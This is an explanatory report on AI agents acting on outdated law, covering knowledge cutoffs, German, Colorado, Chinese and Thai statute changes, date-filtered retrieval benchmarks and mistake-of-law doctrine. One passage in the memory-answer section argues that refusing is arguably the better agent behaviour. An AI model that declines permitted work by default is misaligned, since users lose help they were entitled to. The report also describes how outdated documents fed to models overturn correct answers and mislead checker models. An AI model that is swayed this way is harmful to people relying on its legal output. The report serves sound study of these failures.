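# Outdated legal knowledge in AI agents and the excuse of mistake of law

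## How an AI agent comes to act on outdated law

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as sending messages, filing forms or placing orders. Most agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. The model learns about the law during training, but legislatures and courts keep changing the law afterwards, so an agent can act on a rule that no longer applies. Somebody may lose a right or commit an offence as a result, and a court may have to decide who is legally responsible. Criminal law has an old doctrine of mistake of law for people in a similar position. A mistake of law is a false belief about what the law forbids or requires, including ignorance that a rule exists. Courts developed the doctrine for human beings, and how far it applies to software is unsettled.

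### What a model knows, and up to when

A language model holds its knowledge in its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts well how a text continues. It doesn't store statutes as separate entries that can be replaced when a legislature amends them. The more often a rule appears in the training text, the more strongly it influences the parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), a study of how language models handle German statutes, attributes the problem to the mismatch between a static model and changing law.

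A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. The company that trains the model (its developer) can train it further on newer text. But Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, point out that this is often impractical and can damage what the model learned before, so major updates mostly wait for the next release. A model's knowledge therefore gets more out of date while it is in service. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, that model has a cutoff of January 2026, went on sale on 9 June 2026 and will not retire before 9 June 2027. Its knowledge was more than four months old at launch and will be more than sixteen months old by the earliest date it could retire. Older models lag further behind. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists cutoffs from August 2023 to January 2026, with a warning that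 a model may not have accurate information about later events.

A model may give no warning that its legal knowledge is out of date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B an indirect question about whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. The European Union had made that figure its limit in February 2024, but the model's training data probably ended in October 2023. It answered from older, less protective American thresholds without any sign of doubt. The example is imperfect, because the model used rules from the wrong jurisdiction as well as old ones. Still, an employer who acted on the answer would have had no reason to check it.

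A model's stated cutoff doesn't guarantee full knowledge up to that date. *Dated Data* (2024) distinguished the cutoff a developer reports from the "effective cutoff", the date to which a model's knowledge of a given source reaches, and found large differences between the two. One cause is that web pages collected in a given month include a great deal of older material. Another is that the software used to remove duplicates is imperfect, so old versions of a document survive in the data. Law seems especially exposed to this, because a section that stood unchanged for twenty years will have far more commentary, template letters and forum answers on the web than an amendment made last month. This is an inference from how such data accumulate, though Prior and colleagues cite the same pattern in medicine, where models often give outdated verdicts because their training data contain so much older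 literature.

Pęzik and colleagues compared models' stated cutoffs with how well the models answered questions about the news. They used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025. After checking these by hand, they kept 1,713, about seven for each week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the news broke. They scored each model's answers from 0 to 2 and used a statistical procedure to find the dates at which the average dropped. The average for xAI's Grok-4 dropped in late 2024, which is consistent with its stated cutoff of November 2024. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a stated cutoff of January 2025, but its average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a stated cutoff of July 2024, but its scores fell sharply from September 2023.

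Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer nearly half the questions from its middle period, so part of the early drop may reflect reluctance rather than ignorance. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones have later cutoffs. The questions were also about news, which gets far more coverage than a change to a tenancy code, so knowledge of statutes probably declines earlier than these dates suggest. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% of the questions past its limit and got most of the rest wrong, which is the most worrying result for agents. Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't help either, since Grok-4 gave a date a year too early and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021.

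Anthropic now publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff" for each model as separate entries, which makes sense only if the two can come apart. (For Claude Fable 5 they coincide.)

The usual remedy for old knowledge is retrieval, which means fetching documents when a question is asked and giving them to the model to work from. Many agents can do this, but they have to recognize that the answer may have changed, and Pęzik and colleagues note that models with search sometimes fail to do so. The results also depend on how clearly the available sources show the current law, and sometimes they barely show it at all.

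### How the law changes

A legislature amends a statute by changing its wording and repeals it by removing it. A court overrules an earlier decision when it abandons the rule that decision laid down. The wording of the statute may then stay the same, so someone who checks only the text will miss the change.

A new rule also has an effective date, the day from which it applies, which is often not the day it passes. On 8 April 2026, Colorado's governor approved an act on the labelling of local produce, but Colorado General Assembly's *2026 Digest* (2026) gives its effective date as 12 August. Wilson (2026), in *Dozens of New Colorado Laws Went Into Effect Yesterday*, explains that a bill without a "safety clause" takes effect only 90 days after the legislative session ends, because the state constitution gives citizens that time to petition for a referendum. Dozens of laws therefore took effect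 on 12 August, including one that stops gamblers from using credit cards to pay money into sports-betting apps. An agent that topped up its user's betting account by credit card would have been within the rules on 11 August but not the next day.

Delay can also cause the opposite error. A model trained on text from May 2026 could have learned of the new labelling rule as a signed law and applied it three months too soon. Both are version errors, in which the agent applies a version of a rule that is too old or too new for the date of the facts.

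Colorado's AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, shows how many of these changes can affect a single statute. The act gave developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems duties meant to prevent discrimination. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the governor signed it in May 2024 and it was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 the Colorado General Assembly postponed it with *Senate Bill 25B-004*, whose only operative change is to replace "February 1, 2026" with "June 30, 2026". The postponement also took time to come into force, as Plural Policy's *SB 25B-004* (2025) records the governor's signature on 28 August and an effective date of 25 November.

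xAI had sued to block the act, and on 27 April 2026 the US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) barred the state's attorney general from investigating or taking enforcement action over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's coming request for an injunction. The parties had agreed to this, and the court did not decide whether the act was valid. Strictly, the order paused only enforcement, although the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes the law itself as "paused". On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

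Section 1 of the replacement act repeals the old act, but section 5 postpones nearly the whole bill, including that repeal, to 1 January 2027. Read literally, this means the old duties became law on 30 June 2026 and remain so until the end of the year, though a court order kept the attorney general from enforcing them. Practitioners, however, have treated the old act as never taking effect. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) wrote in May that it "will not take effect", and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, called it "never implemented" in November. They are probably right about what matters to a business, but an agent asked in December whether the act applies today would need to consult both statutes and the court order to answer.

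A model trained on data up to mid-2025 could have learned only the February date, and one trained on data up to January 2026 only the June date. A search might not have corrected either model. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) announced on 8 June 2026 that the country's "first real artificial-intelligence enforcement deadline" was 22 days away. By then, six weeks had passed since the court order and more than three weeks since the governor signed the replacement.

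### A landlord and a shop

The first of two cases comes from a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, built by Prior and colleagues. A German landlord sends his tenant an ordinary notice of termination, which arrives on 10 February 2025. The tenant cannot find another flat, and on 20 February he emails an objection explaining his hardship. In the benchmark, the landlord rejects the objection himself. Suppose instead that the landlord leaves his correspondence to an AI agent whose model was trained on data up to November 2024. The agent replies the same day that the objection is invalid because it was not a letter signed by hand.

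That reply would have been correct until the end of 2024. Section 574b of the German Civil Code required the objection in "written form", which means with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025 it has required only "text form", which means a legible declaration on a durable medium that names the person making it, so an email is enough. The agent has made an outdated-law error, which is an answer or act based on a rule that had changed before the relevant date. In this case the rule had changed seven weeks earlier. If the tenant believes the reply and moves out, he gives up his home because of a requirement that no longer exists.

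In the second case, which is invented, an online shop lets an agent run its storefront. The agent lists goods, answers customers, takes payment and orders dispatch. The legislature makes it a crime to sell one of the shop's products from the first of the month, and the agent sells that product on the fifteenth. The model's training ended before the legislature acted, and nobody at the shop has heard of the ban.

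### Mistakes of law and mistakes of fact

Both agents had their facts right. The landlord's agent had an email in front of it and treated it as an email, and the shop's agent sold exactly the product it meant to sell. What failed was the rule, and that makes each error one of law. (To speak of an agent's mistake is shorthand: the old rule left its trace in the parameters and the new one did not.)

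A mistake of fact is a false belief about the situation to which the rule applies. The shop would have made one if the supplier had mislabelled the crates and the shop had taken the banned product for a permitted one. In criminal law, a mistake of fact can clear a defendant if the conduct would have been innocent had the belief been true, but ignorance of the law is generally no excuse. Some mistakes are hard to classify. Someone who remarries in the false belief that her divorce is final is mistaken about her legal status but understands the crime of bigamy, and some courts treat her error like a mistake of fact.

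Software makes it even harder to separate mistakes of law from mistakes of fact. The shopkeeper wrongly believes that the sale is lawful because he wrongly assumes that his agent works from current rules. The first mistake is about law, and the second is about a product he bought. The second explains the first but doesn't turn it into a mistake of fact. Whether it makes the first more forgivable depends on when a person may reasonably rely on a source of law that turns out to be wrong.

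The kind of liability also matters. In a criminal case the state prosecutes and seeks punishment, and for many offences it must prove something about the defendant's state of mind. In a civil case one party makes a claim against another, usually for money or for a ruling on who has which right. The shop faces criminal liability and the landlord faces civil liability. In the landlord's case, a court would ask whether the tenant's objection was valid, and it was, whatever the landlord or his software took the law to be. Mistake of law could matter a great deal to the shopkeeper's defence, but it doesn't help the landlord on that point. It could become relevant to him only if the tenant claimed compensation and the court had to decide whether someone had been careless.

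### Who might have to answer

The landlord is both the user, who gives the agent its tasks, and the principal, on whose behalf it acts. He chose to let the agent write to his tenant on a point of law and could have checked the reply before it went out.

The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into use. In the second case, the shop is both deployer and principal. If the landlord had hired a property manager who ran the agent for many landlords, the manager would be the deployer, and probably better placed than any one landlord to follow changes in tenancy law.

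The developer trained the model, chose the cutoff and knows more than anyone else about what the training data contain, but it does not know that a particular landlord will use the model for a question on section 574b. Statutes do not always distinguish developers from deployers in the same way. Colorado's 2026 act also counts a business that sells or substantially modifies a covered system as a developer, which can include a software company that trained nothing itself. The act also provides that using automated technology in the decisions it covers, such as those on jobs, housing and credit, is no defence to liability under other laws.

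The state belongs on the list because it makes and publishes the law. Prior and colleagues found that Germany offers no public, legally authoritative, machine-readable database of past versions of its statutes, so they had to take those versions from a privately run website. A state that expects everyone to know the law but publishes it in a form that software cannot reliably use plays some part when an AI agent acts on outdated law.

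Both cases raise three questions. The first is whose mistake it is when an agent applies a rule that is no longer in force. It could be the agent's, if software can make a mistake in the legal sense, or that of a person or company behind it. The second is whether the mistake excuses anyone, given that the shopkeeper relied on a source he had some reason to trust. The third is who has to keep the agent's legal knowledge current, when the developer, the deployer and the user can each say that one of the others is responsible.

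## Experiments on amended statutes, with and without looking them up

Researchers can measure how often a model applies an outdated rule by asking it about cases whose outcome depends on the change. Prior and colleagues, whose benchmark supplied the landlord's case, built a set of 312 such questions on German federal statutes and published their results in May 2026.

### The German questions

Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview drafted the questions. A program picked a random section from one of six statutes, covering civil law, commercial law, criminal procedure, building, income tax and tax procedure, and showed the model two successive versions of it. If the model found a substantive change, such as a new deadline, amount or requirement of form, it wrote a short case with dates and an answer that depended on the change. If it found none, the program picked again. Random selection kept the set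 from filling up with textbook cases, which probably appear many times in models' training data.

Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed 697 drafts and accepted 312, fewer than half. Some of the rejected drafts tested a purely editorial change or had the same answer under both versions of the statute. Others combined several questions or contained legal errors.

Of the accepted questions, 115 concern amendments that took effect after 1 November 2024. The researchers put these to ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose training data end earlier. The other 197 questions describe past events, and an older version of the law governs at least part of the answer. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. This was unlawful at the time, but an amendment of August 2017 would have allowed it. Eighty-four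 of these historical questions are harder because the answer draws on several sections at once. ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 answered the historical questions.

Each model answered in four settings: from memory alone, with web search, and with two forms of retrieval that use a date filter. The filter admits only the versions of a law in force on the date of the facts. Another Google model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded the answers from 0 to 1 on four criteria: the outcome, the legal reasoning, the choice of provisions, and the version of those provisions.

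Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, argue that an AI model used to judge other models shares the bias it is supposed to detect, and may accept a figure from the wrong year because it matches the judge's own memory. This is less of a concern here because the judge had a reference answer and a legal expert independently scored 192 of the same answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the expert and the judge reached 0.75 overall, 0.86 on outcomes and 0.55 on whether an answer cited the right provisions, so the figures on outcomes are the most trustworthy.

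### Answers from memory

Without any help, ChatGPT-5.1 reached a fully correct outcome on 40% of the 115 questions about recent amendments, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24%. The 40% overstates ChatGPT-5.1's knowledge of the amendments, because many of the questions have only two possible outcomes (the tenant's objection is valid or it isn't), and guessing would get about half of those right. Neither model gave any answer with fully correct reasoning, and ChatGPT-5.1 earned full marks for the version of the law it applied in only 14% of its answers.

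Both models did worse than chance, probably because they applied the old law. Reviewers had discarded draft questions in which the old and amended versions of the statute led to the same result, so a model that correctly applied the old rule would usually get the outcome wrong.

The instructions also required the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to reply with a fixed sentence if the information was insufficient. In the memory setting they received no legal texts, so on a literal reading the fixed sentence was always the right reply. ChatGPT-5.1 never used it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 used it 22 times, which accounts for part of its lower score. If those refusals all scored zero, about 30% of its actual answers had a fully correct outcome. Refusing is arguably the better behaviour for an agent, since a landlord loses little when his software prompts him to check the law and may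 lose a good deal when it writes the wrong letter.

Models differed just as widely on the historical questions. Working from memory, Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer 25 of the 113 questions that depended on a single section, DeepSeek v3.2 declined 19, and ChatGPT-5.2 declined one. But a model is unlikely to decline without some sign that its answer may be wrong, and a model trained on the old section 574b has no obvious gap in its knowledge because it learned a rule that used to be correct.

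### Retrieval with a date filter

The retrieval system that Prior and colleagues built works in five steps, which the landlord's case can illustrate.

1. **Extract the date.** A pattern-matching rule finds the date in the question, here February 2025.
2. **Identify the statute.** The model names the statute that governs the problem, here the Civil Code.
3. **Filter the versions.** The system discards every version that was not in force on that date. Section 574b as it stood until the end of 2024 drops out.
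4. **Fetch the sections.** One variant converts the question and the statute's passages into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and takes the six nearest passages. The other variant shows the model the statute's table of contents and lets it choose. Both then supply the full text of the chosen sections.
5. **Answer.** The model works from that text, which in this case asks only for text form.

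The improvement was large. ChatGPT-5.1 reached a fully correct outcome on 83% of the questions about recent amendments with either variant, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so on 83% with the table of contents and 87% with the similarity search. The two variants did not differ significantly on these questions. The date filter mattered more than the search method. When the researchers removed it for a subset of questions, accuracy fell substantially, although they give no figure.

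The table shows the percentage of answers whose outcome earned full marks. The last column gives the result for the table-of-contents variant first, then the result for the similarity search.

| Model | Questions | Memory | Web search | Date-filtered retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Recent amendment (115) | 40 | 47 | 83 / 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Recent amendment (115) | 24 | 63 | 83 / 87 |
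| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older version, one section (113) | 50 | 47 | 73 / 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older version, one section (113) | 35 | 64 | 81 / 79 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Older version, one section (113) | 37 | 40 | 44 / 50 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older version, several sections (84) | 43 | 39 | 62 / 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older version, several sections (84) | 26 | 64 | 79 / 74 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Older version, several sections (84) | 27 | 30 | 45 / 39 |

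Retrieval helped some models more than others. With it, DeepSeek v3.2 correctly answered barely half of even the simpler historical questions. ChatGPT-5.2 declined to answer between 11 and 20 questions in each of its retrieval runs, far more than it did from memory, which suggests that it declined because the system sometimes retrieved too little information.

With retrieval, only 46% to 51% of answers on the recent amendments earned full marks for reasoning, even though more than 80% had the right outcome. The strictness of the measure partly explains this. Average scores with retrieval across all four criteria were between 0.78 and 0.88, so many of the imperfect answers must have been nearly right. But some of the errors were real. Only 70% to 75% of the answers earned full marks for the version applied, which is surprising because the system had already removed the other versions. One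 possible cause is that the model picked the wrong statute in step 2 or the search missed the relevant section in step 4. The filter can't help in either case, and the model has to rely on memory. This is a guess, because the researchers did not sort the errors by step.

Applying several provisions together was harder still. Even with retrieval, no model earned full marks for reasoning on more than 37% of its answers to the historical questions that needed more than one section.

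Newer models have done better on a narrower task. Cymbler and colleagues wrote 209 questions about figures in the French tax code, such as the threshold or tariff that applied on a given date. They tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and a program checked whether each answer named the right article and the exact figure. On average, the models got 3.0% right from memory, 2.7% when given the current text of the right article, and 98.3% with retrieval from a collection of 32,436 dated versions.

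The two low figures result mostly from the study's design. The team had dropped every question that any of the models tested at that stage could answer from memory in four attempts, and for all but one of the remaining questions, the correct number no longer appeared in the current text. The high figure is the main finding, and every model reached at least 95%. But the models only had to find a number in the right version of an article, and 84% of the questions gave the article number. The German questions also required the model to apply the rule to a set of facts, which probably explains much of the gap between 98% and 83%.

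### Why open web search does worse

Most commercial agents can search the web, but in the German study web search raised ChatGPT-5.1's score on the recent amendments only from 40% to 47%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gained far more, from 24% to 63%, but still did much worse than with date-filtered retrieval.

One weakness of built-in search is that the model may not use it. ChatGPT and Claude used their own search tools and chose their own queries, whereas the retrieval system fetched statutes for every question. ChatGPT-5.1 may have gained so little because it did not always search, but the study does not report how often each model searched.

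Search engines also favour recent pages, which should help with finding a new amendment but makes older versions of a statute harder to find. Prior and colleagues split the historical questions at October 2014 and found that models with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher on the later ones. In the other settings, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

*Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that web search results often cut provisions short and mix them with commentary. A law firm's article may describe a rule accurately when it is published, but the page won't change when the rule does. An agent might find a page like the June announcement about Colorado's AI Act.

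Fan and colleagues tried to train an agent to search better through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Their agent, LegalSearch-R1, runs on a small model with 7 billion parameters and answers questions on Chinese law. It can search the web, open pages, and consult a database of 16 Chinese statutes in all their past versions, with the dates each version was in force. The database has a date filter much like the German one. A language model extracts the date from the query, and the system then searches only the versions valid at that time.

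Most legal search agents rarely put a date in their queries. The comparison agents, built on the same base model, issued between 97 and 227 queries with a date during testing, while LegalSearch-R1 issued 502 on its main test set. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to LegalSearch-R1's training, though none of the other agents had the same combination of tools.

When the task was to recite an article as it stood in a given year, LegalSearch-R1 scored 96.7 out of 100 for overlap with the official wording. The best comparison agent scored 54.0, and DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model working from memory, scored 63.3. (Without retrieval, models did best on versions from shortly before their training ended.)

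The agent averaged 55.9 across seven legal tasks, against 50.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2, but nearly all of that lead comes from the recitation task. On the other six tasks, which include predicting charges and advising on real legal questions, the averages are 49.1 and 48.4. Keeping up with a large model is impressive for one so small, but having the right text did not make the agent much better at applying it.

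### When the retrieved text is itself out of date

Retrieval moves the problem of outdated law from the model's memory to the document collection. If the collection contains an old version of a statute, the model may follow it even when it would have given the current rule without retrieval.

*BLT* (2023) gave models an altered section of the United States Code and asked them to return its text. In 17 of 1,000 trials, Claude 2.1 returned the original wording, presumably from memory. A lawyer who pasted in an amended statute could therefore have received an answer based on the old version.

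Recent experiments suggest that models now rely too much on the documents they are given. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 changes in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. One was the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, a precedent that for forty years had required courts to defer to federal agencies. The researchers identified the questions a model answered correctly without help, then asked them again after giving it one outdated document.

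On the legal questions, the outdated document overturned 20% and 35% of the correct answers from two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and 62% and 61% of those from two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. These models date from 2024, but GPT-5.5 was no less vulnerable in a separate test on medicine, where it changed 74 of its 83 correct answers to wrong ones.

The legal test was harsh because the prompt called the document the "most current" and told the model to follow it if it conflicted with what the model already knew. In medicine, the smaller Llama and Qwen models lost 66% and 75% of their correct answers when told to follow the document, compared with 30% and 37% under neutral wording with no such instruction. Deployers still have good reason to tell an agent to prefer the documents it retrieves, because that is how retrieval corrects outdated knowledge, but the same preference causes errors when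 the documents are out of date. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied current documents on the medical questions, the models corrected 97% to 100% of their earlier errors.

Dating the document helps surprisingly little. In a further test, the researchers showed models the same old text twice, once with a date on which it still applied and once with a date after it had lapsed. The larger Llama and Qwen models correctly changed their answers in only 7 and 6 of 50 cases, respectively. When the text also stated when the old rule had stopped applying, they did so in 47 to 50 cases. The smaller models improved much less. This is a reason for anyone building a legal database to store the date on which each version ceased to apply, and to show it to the model if the system doesn't filter by it. Ranking newer documents higher reduced the damage by only 5 to 10 percentage points, even with accurate dates.

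A deployer might also have a second model check whether the law the agent cites is still in force before the agent acts. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested such checkers on internet standards, whose publisher keeps an exact record of which document replaced which. Given that record, four models each caught 47 or 48 of 48 outdated citations, while a simple lookup in the record would have caught all 48.

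The researchers then deleted half the entries, so that the record listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The checkers still had the titles, dates and summaries of both the old document and its replacement. GPT-5.5 had caught 23 of the 24 from those alone, but caught 9 when the faulty record was added. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 23 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and the small open model Gemma 4 from 13 to none. The checkers passed most of the missed citations without comment.

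Warning the first three models that the record was incomplete brought them back to roughly their earlier level, but false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5, for example, again objected to 8 of 48 documents that were still valid. The experiment covered only the replacement of whole documents. Statutes usually change a few words at a time, as section 574b did, and such small changes may be harder to spot. Such a checker can still catch an agent that ignores a good record, but it offers much less protection against a gap in the record.

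### Building the current text from amendments

Records of statutes are sometimes out of date. A legislature usually publishes an amendment as a set of instructions, such as "replace '3,000' with '5,000'", and someone has to apply them to the old text, which lawyers call consolidation. Prior, Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes*, found that by 30 July 2025 the German government's website had not incorporated a change to the telecommunications privacy act, more than fourteen months after the change took effect. An agent that consulted the official site would have retrieved the old text.

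The same researchers tested whether a language model could do the consolidation. They gave GPT-4.1-mini the old text and the amendment for 908 amended sections from four German codes, and compared its output with the published version. The two matched exactly in 50% of cases overall, 76% for the Criminal Code and 30% for the Income Tax Act. For 117 chains of successive amendments, averaging just under three amendments each, only 21% of the results were exactly right. An error early in a chain tends to spread, because a later amendment may refer to words that the model failed to insert.

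A legal expert examined 100 of the imperfect texts and judged that the errors had no real effect on the meaning in 27 and a limited or technical effect in 24. In another 36, the errors materially changed the content of the section, and in 12 they affected something critical to people's rights, for example by confusing "may" with "must". If the sample is representative, roughly a quarter of the single amendments produced a text with a serious legal error. These errors were hard to detect with standard similarity measures, on which the output averaged about 97% similarity to the correct version.

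The source material caused some of the errors. The amendments came from PDF files with several columns, and mistakes in extracting the text carried through to the result, especially for the tax code. Prior, Hof and colleagues contrast this with a Japanese system of 2008 that worked from structured files and reached 99.47% accuracy with sixteen hand-written patterns. In France, Etcheverry (2025), in *Algorithm for Automatic Legislative Text Consolidation*, reported a success rate of more than 63% on a difficult bill, using a process that takes a few hours. GPT-4.1-mini was also small and cheap, and current models would probably do better. Even so, when an agent assembles the current law from the official gazette, someone needs to check the text, and the format in which a state publishes its amendments may matter as much as the model.

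### From exam questions to agents at work

These results are better evidence about methods than about the error rates of today's agents. ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 are several releases old, and the newest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also have successors. A later model may know the 2025 version of section 574b and search more readily when it is unsure, but it will still have a training cutoff. The benefit of dated versions of statutes is more likely to last, since it appeared in two countries and across models of very different sizes.

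The experiments also don't measure how often an agent makes an outdated-law error in ordinary work. The researchers chose only questions whose answers were affected by the change of law, whereas most of the rules an agent applies on a given day have not changed since its training. If 2% of an agent's legal tasks depended on a recent amendment and it got 60% of those wrong, it would make such an error in about 1.2% of its legal tasks. The 2% is invented. The true figure surely varies a great deal between, say, tax law and the law of wills, and we can't convert a benchmark score into a rate of harm without knowing it.

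Exam questions are also easier than real work because they make it clear that there is a legal problem. A model asked whether a tenant's objection is valid can tell that it should consider tenancy law. The shop's agent in the second case receives an order for a product, and nothing in the order suggests a legal question. Even a system that always retrieves the right statute won't help if the agent never uses it. None of these experiments tested whether agents recognize when they need to look up the law, and failing to recognize this seems at least as likely to cause trouble as a failed search.

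Dates are also less clear in real tasks. The German system relies on a date in the question, and the reviewers made sure each question had one clear legal issue. A landlord may just tell his agent to answer the tenant's email, leaving the agent to work out whether the relevant date is when the tenant wrote, when the notice arrived, or today. A pattern-matching rule would have trouble with an email thread containing six dates, and choosing the wrong one would make the filter remove the right version of the statute.

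The scores also treat all wrong answers alike, although the consequences of acting on them differ greatly. An agent that drafts a letter for the landlord to approve gives him a chance to catch the error, but an agent that sends the letter itself or ships the banned product leaves no such chance. For some acts, the reasoning hardly matters as long as the outcome is right, but a letter that cites the wrong provision may mislead its recipient even if its conclusion is correct.

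Finally, none of the experiments tested practising lawyers on the same questions under ordinary working conditions, so it's hard to say whether an 83% success rate is good or bad. People make these errors too. In October 2019 the Higher Administrative Court of Baden-Württemberg barred evening and Sunday afternoon matches at SC Freiburg's new football stadium. According to Prior, Hof and colleagues, the court relied on noise limits that a revised regulation had replaced two years earlier. The new limits, which allowed five more decibels, were in force when the stadium received its building permit in November 2018.

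## Experiments on choosing the version of a law that governs the facts

The court in the Freiburg case should have used the newest noise limits, but the newest text is often the wrong one for older events. A new law doesn't usually apply to things that happened before it took effect, a principle lawyers call non-retroactivity. People can only follow the rules that exist when they act, so courts normally apply the law that was in force at the time.

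Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, describe a Thai case in which an insured woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed the lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the act did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model that relies on the current text will wrongly award the sister the money. The researchers also checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that 51% cited at least one provision that the legislature had since amended or repealed.

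Old law can stay relevant for decades. In 2014 Austria's Supreme Court applied pre-reform rules to a 1990 contract and enforced its penalty clause in full, according to *The Institutional Window* (2026). *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* (2025) notes that, as an exception, a more lenient criminal law can apply to conduct from before its enactment. A legislature can also write special rules for the transition. Legal theorists therefore distinguish whether a rule is in force today from whether it applies to a given set of facts.

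### The Chinese Civil Code benchmark

At the start of 2021 a single Civil Code replaced China's separate statutes on contracts, property, marriage, inheritance and several other subjects. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used this change to test whether models choose the right version of the law. The researchers collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. Courts had applied the old statutes in half of them and the Code in the other half. The models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and had to name the provisions that apply. The provisions the court had cited served as the answer key.

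The score for a case is a fraction:

score = provisions on which model and court agree, version included ÷ provisions that the model or the court selected

Suppose a court applied two rules of the old Contract Law, one on performance and one on breach. A model selects the old rule on performance, the Civil Code's version of the rule on breach, and a rule on damages that the court did not use. Together, the model and the court selected three rules, counting both versions of the breach rule as one. They agree only on the performance rule, so the score is 1/3. The model would have scored 0 if it had selected only the court's two rules, but both in their Civil Code versions.

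Huang and colleagues tested nine models on 100 cases of each kind, repeated the test with four random samples, and averaged the results. The table gives these averages for each model's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. The last column shows the effect of a short reminder about timing.

| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases with reminder |
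|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

Without the reminder, every model scored above 0.70 when the Code governed and below 0.25 when the old law did. The researchers sorted the errors, weighting them so that cases requiring many laws did not count for more than cases requiring one. Applying the new law to old facts accounted for 69% to 94% of the weighted errors, depending on the model. Applying the old law to new facts never accounted for more than 14%, although the models had just as many chances to make that error.

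Newer models do better, but the gap remains. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.41 on old-law cases and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.32. When GPT-5.6 Sol moved from no reasoning to medium effort, its old-law score rose from 0.12 to 0.41 while its new-law score fell from 0.79 to 0.68, which is still a clear net gain.

The Civil Code kept much of the earlier law, so a model can cite the wrong version and still decide the case correctly. These scores therefore don't measure how often a model would reach the wrong result. The Thai study gives better evidence of this. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 models the correct sections, either as they stood on the day of the decision or as they stand now, and graded the answers out of 10 by the standards of the Thai bar examination. Reading the current text lowered the score by 0.45 points where the amendment had changed the rule, but not where it had changed only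 the wording. With the version in force on the day of the decision, the models agreed with the court's verdict only 1.6 percentage points more often on amended law and 4.5 points more often on repealed law, so most of the benefit was in their reasoning.

A version error probably changes the outcome of ordinary litigation much less often than the German benchmark might suggest, because Prior and colleagues kept only questions where the version decided the answer. However, the Thai models were fairly weak. None scored above 5.8 even with the right text, and the stronger models' scores fell more when they read the wrong text.

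### Knowing the rule and applying it

Huang and colleagues tested whether the models produced the Chinese results because they didn't know the old law. In each of 50 questions, they showed the models a provision and asked which of two statutes it came from. One provision let only the descendants of a dead child inherit in that child's place. The correct answer was the old Succession Law, because the Code also gives the right to the children of a dead brother or sister. The models got 88% to 100% of the 50 questions right. They also scored above 80% on 16 questions about the transition, such as which law governs a dispute over events from before 2021.

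The researchers conclude that missing knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause. That seems right for the Civil Code, but the questions were far easier than the cases, since guessing would get half of them right. Recalling a version is harder than recognizing one. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked models to name the version of a Chinese statute in force on a given date, and the best model scored only 61%. In 85% of the errors, on average, the models named the right statute but gave the wrong version label.

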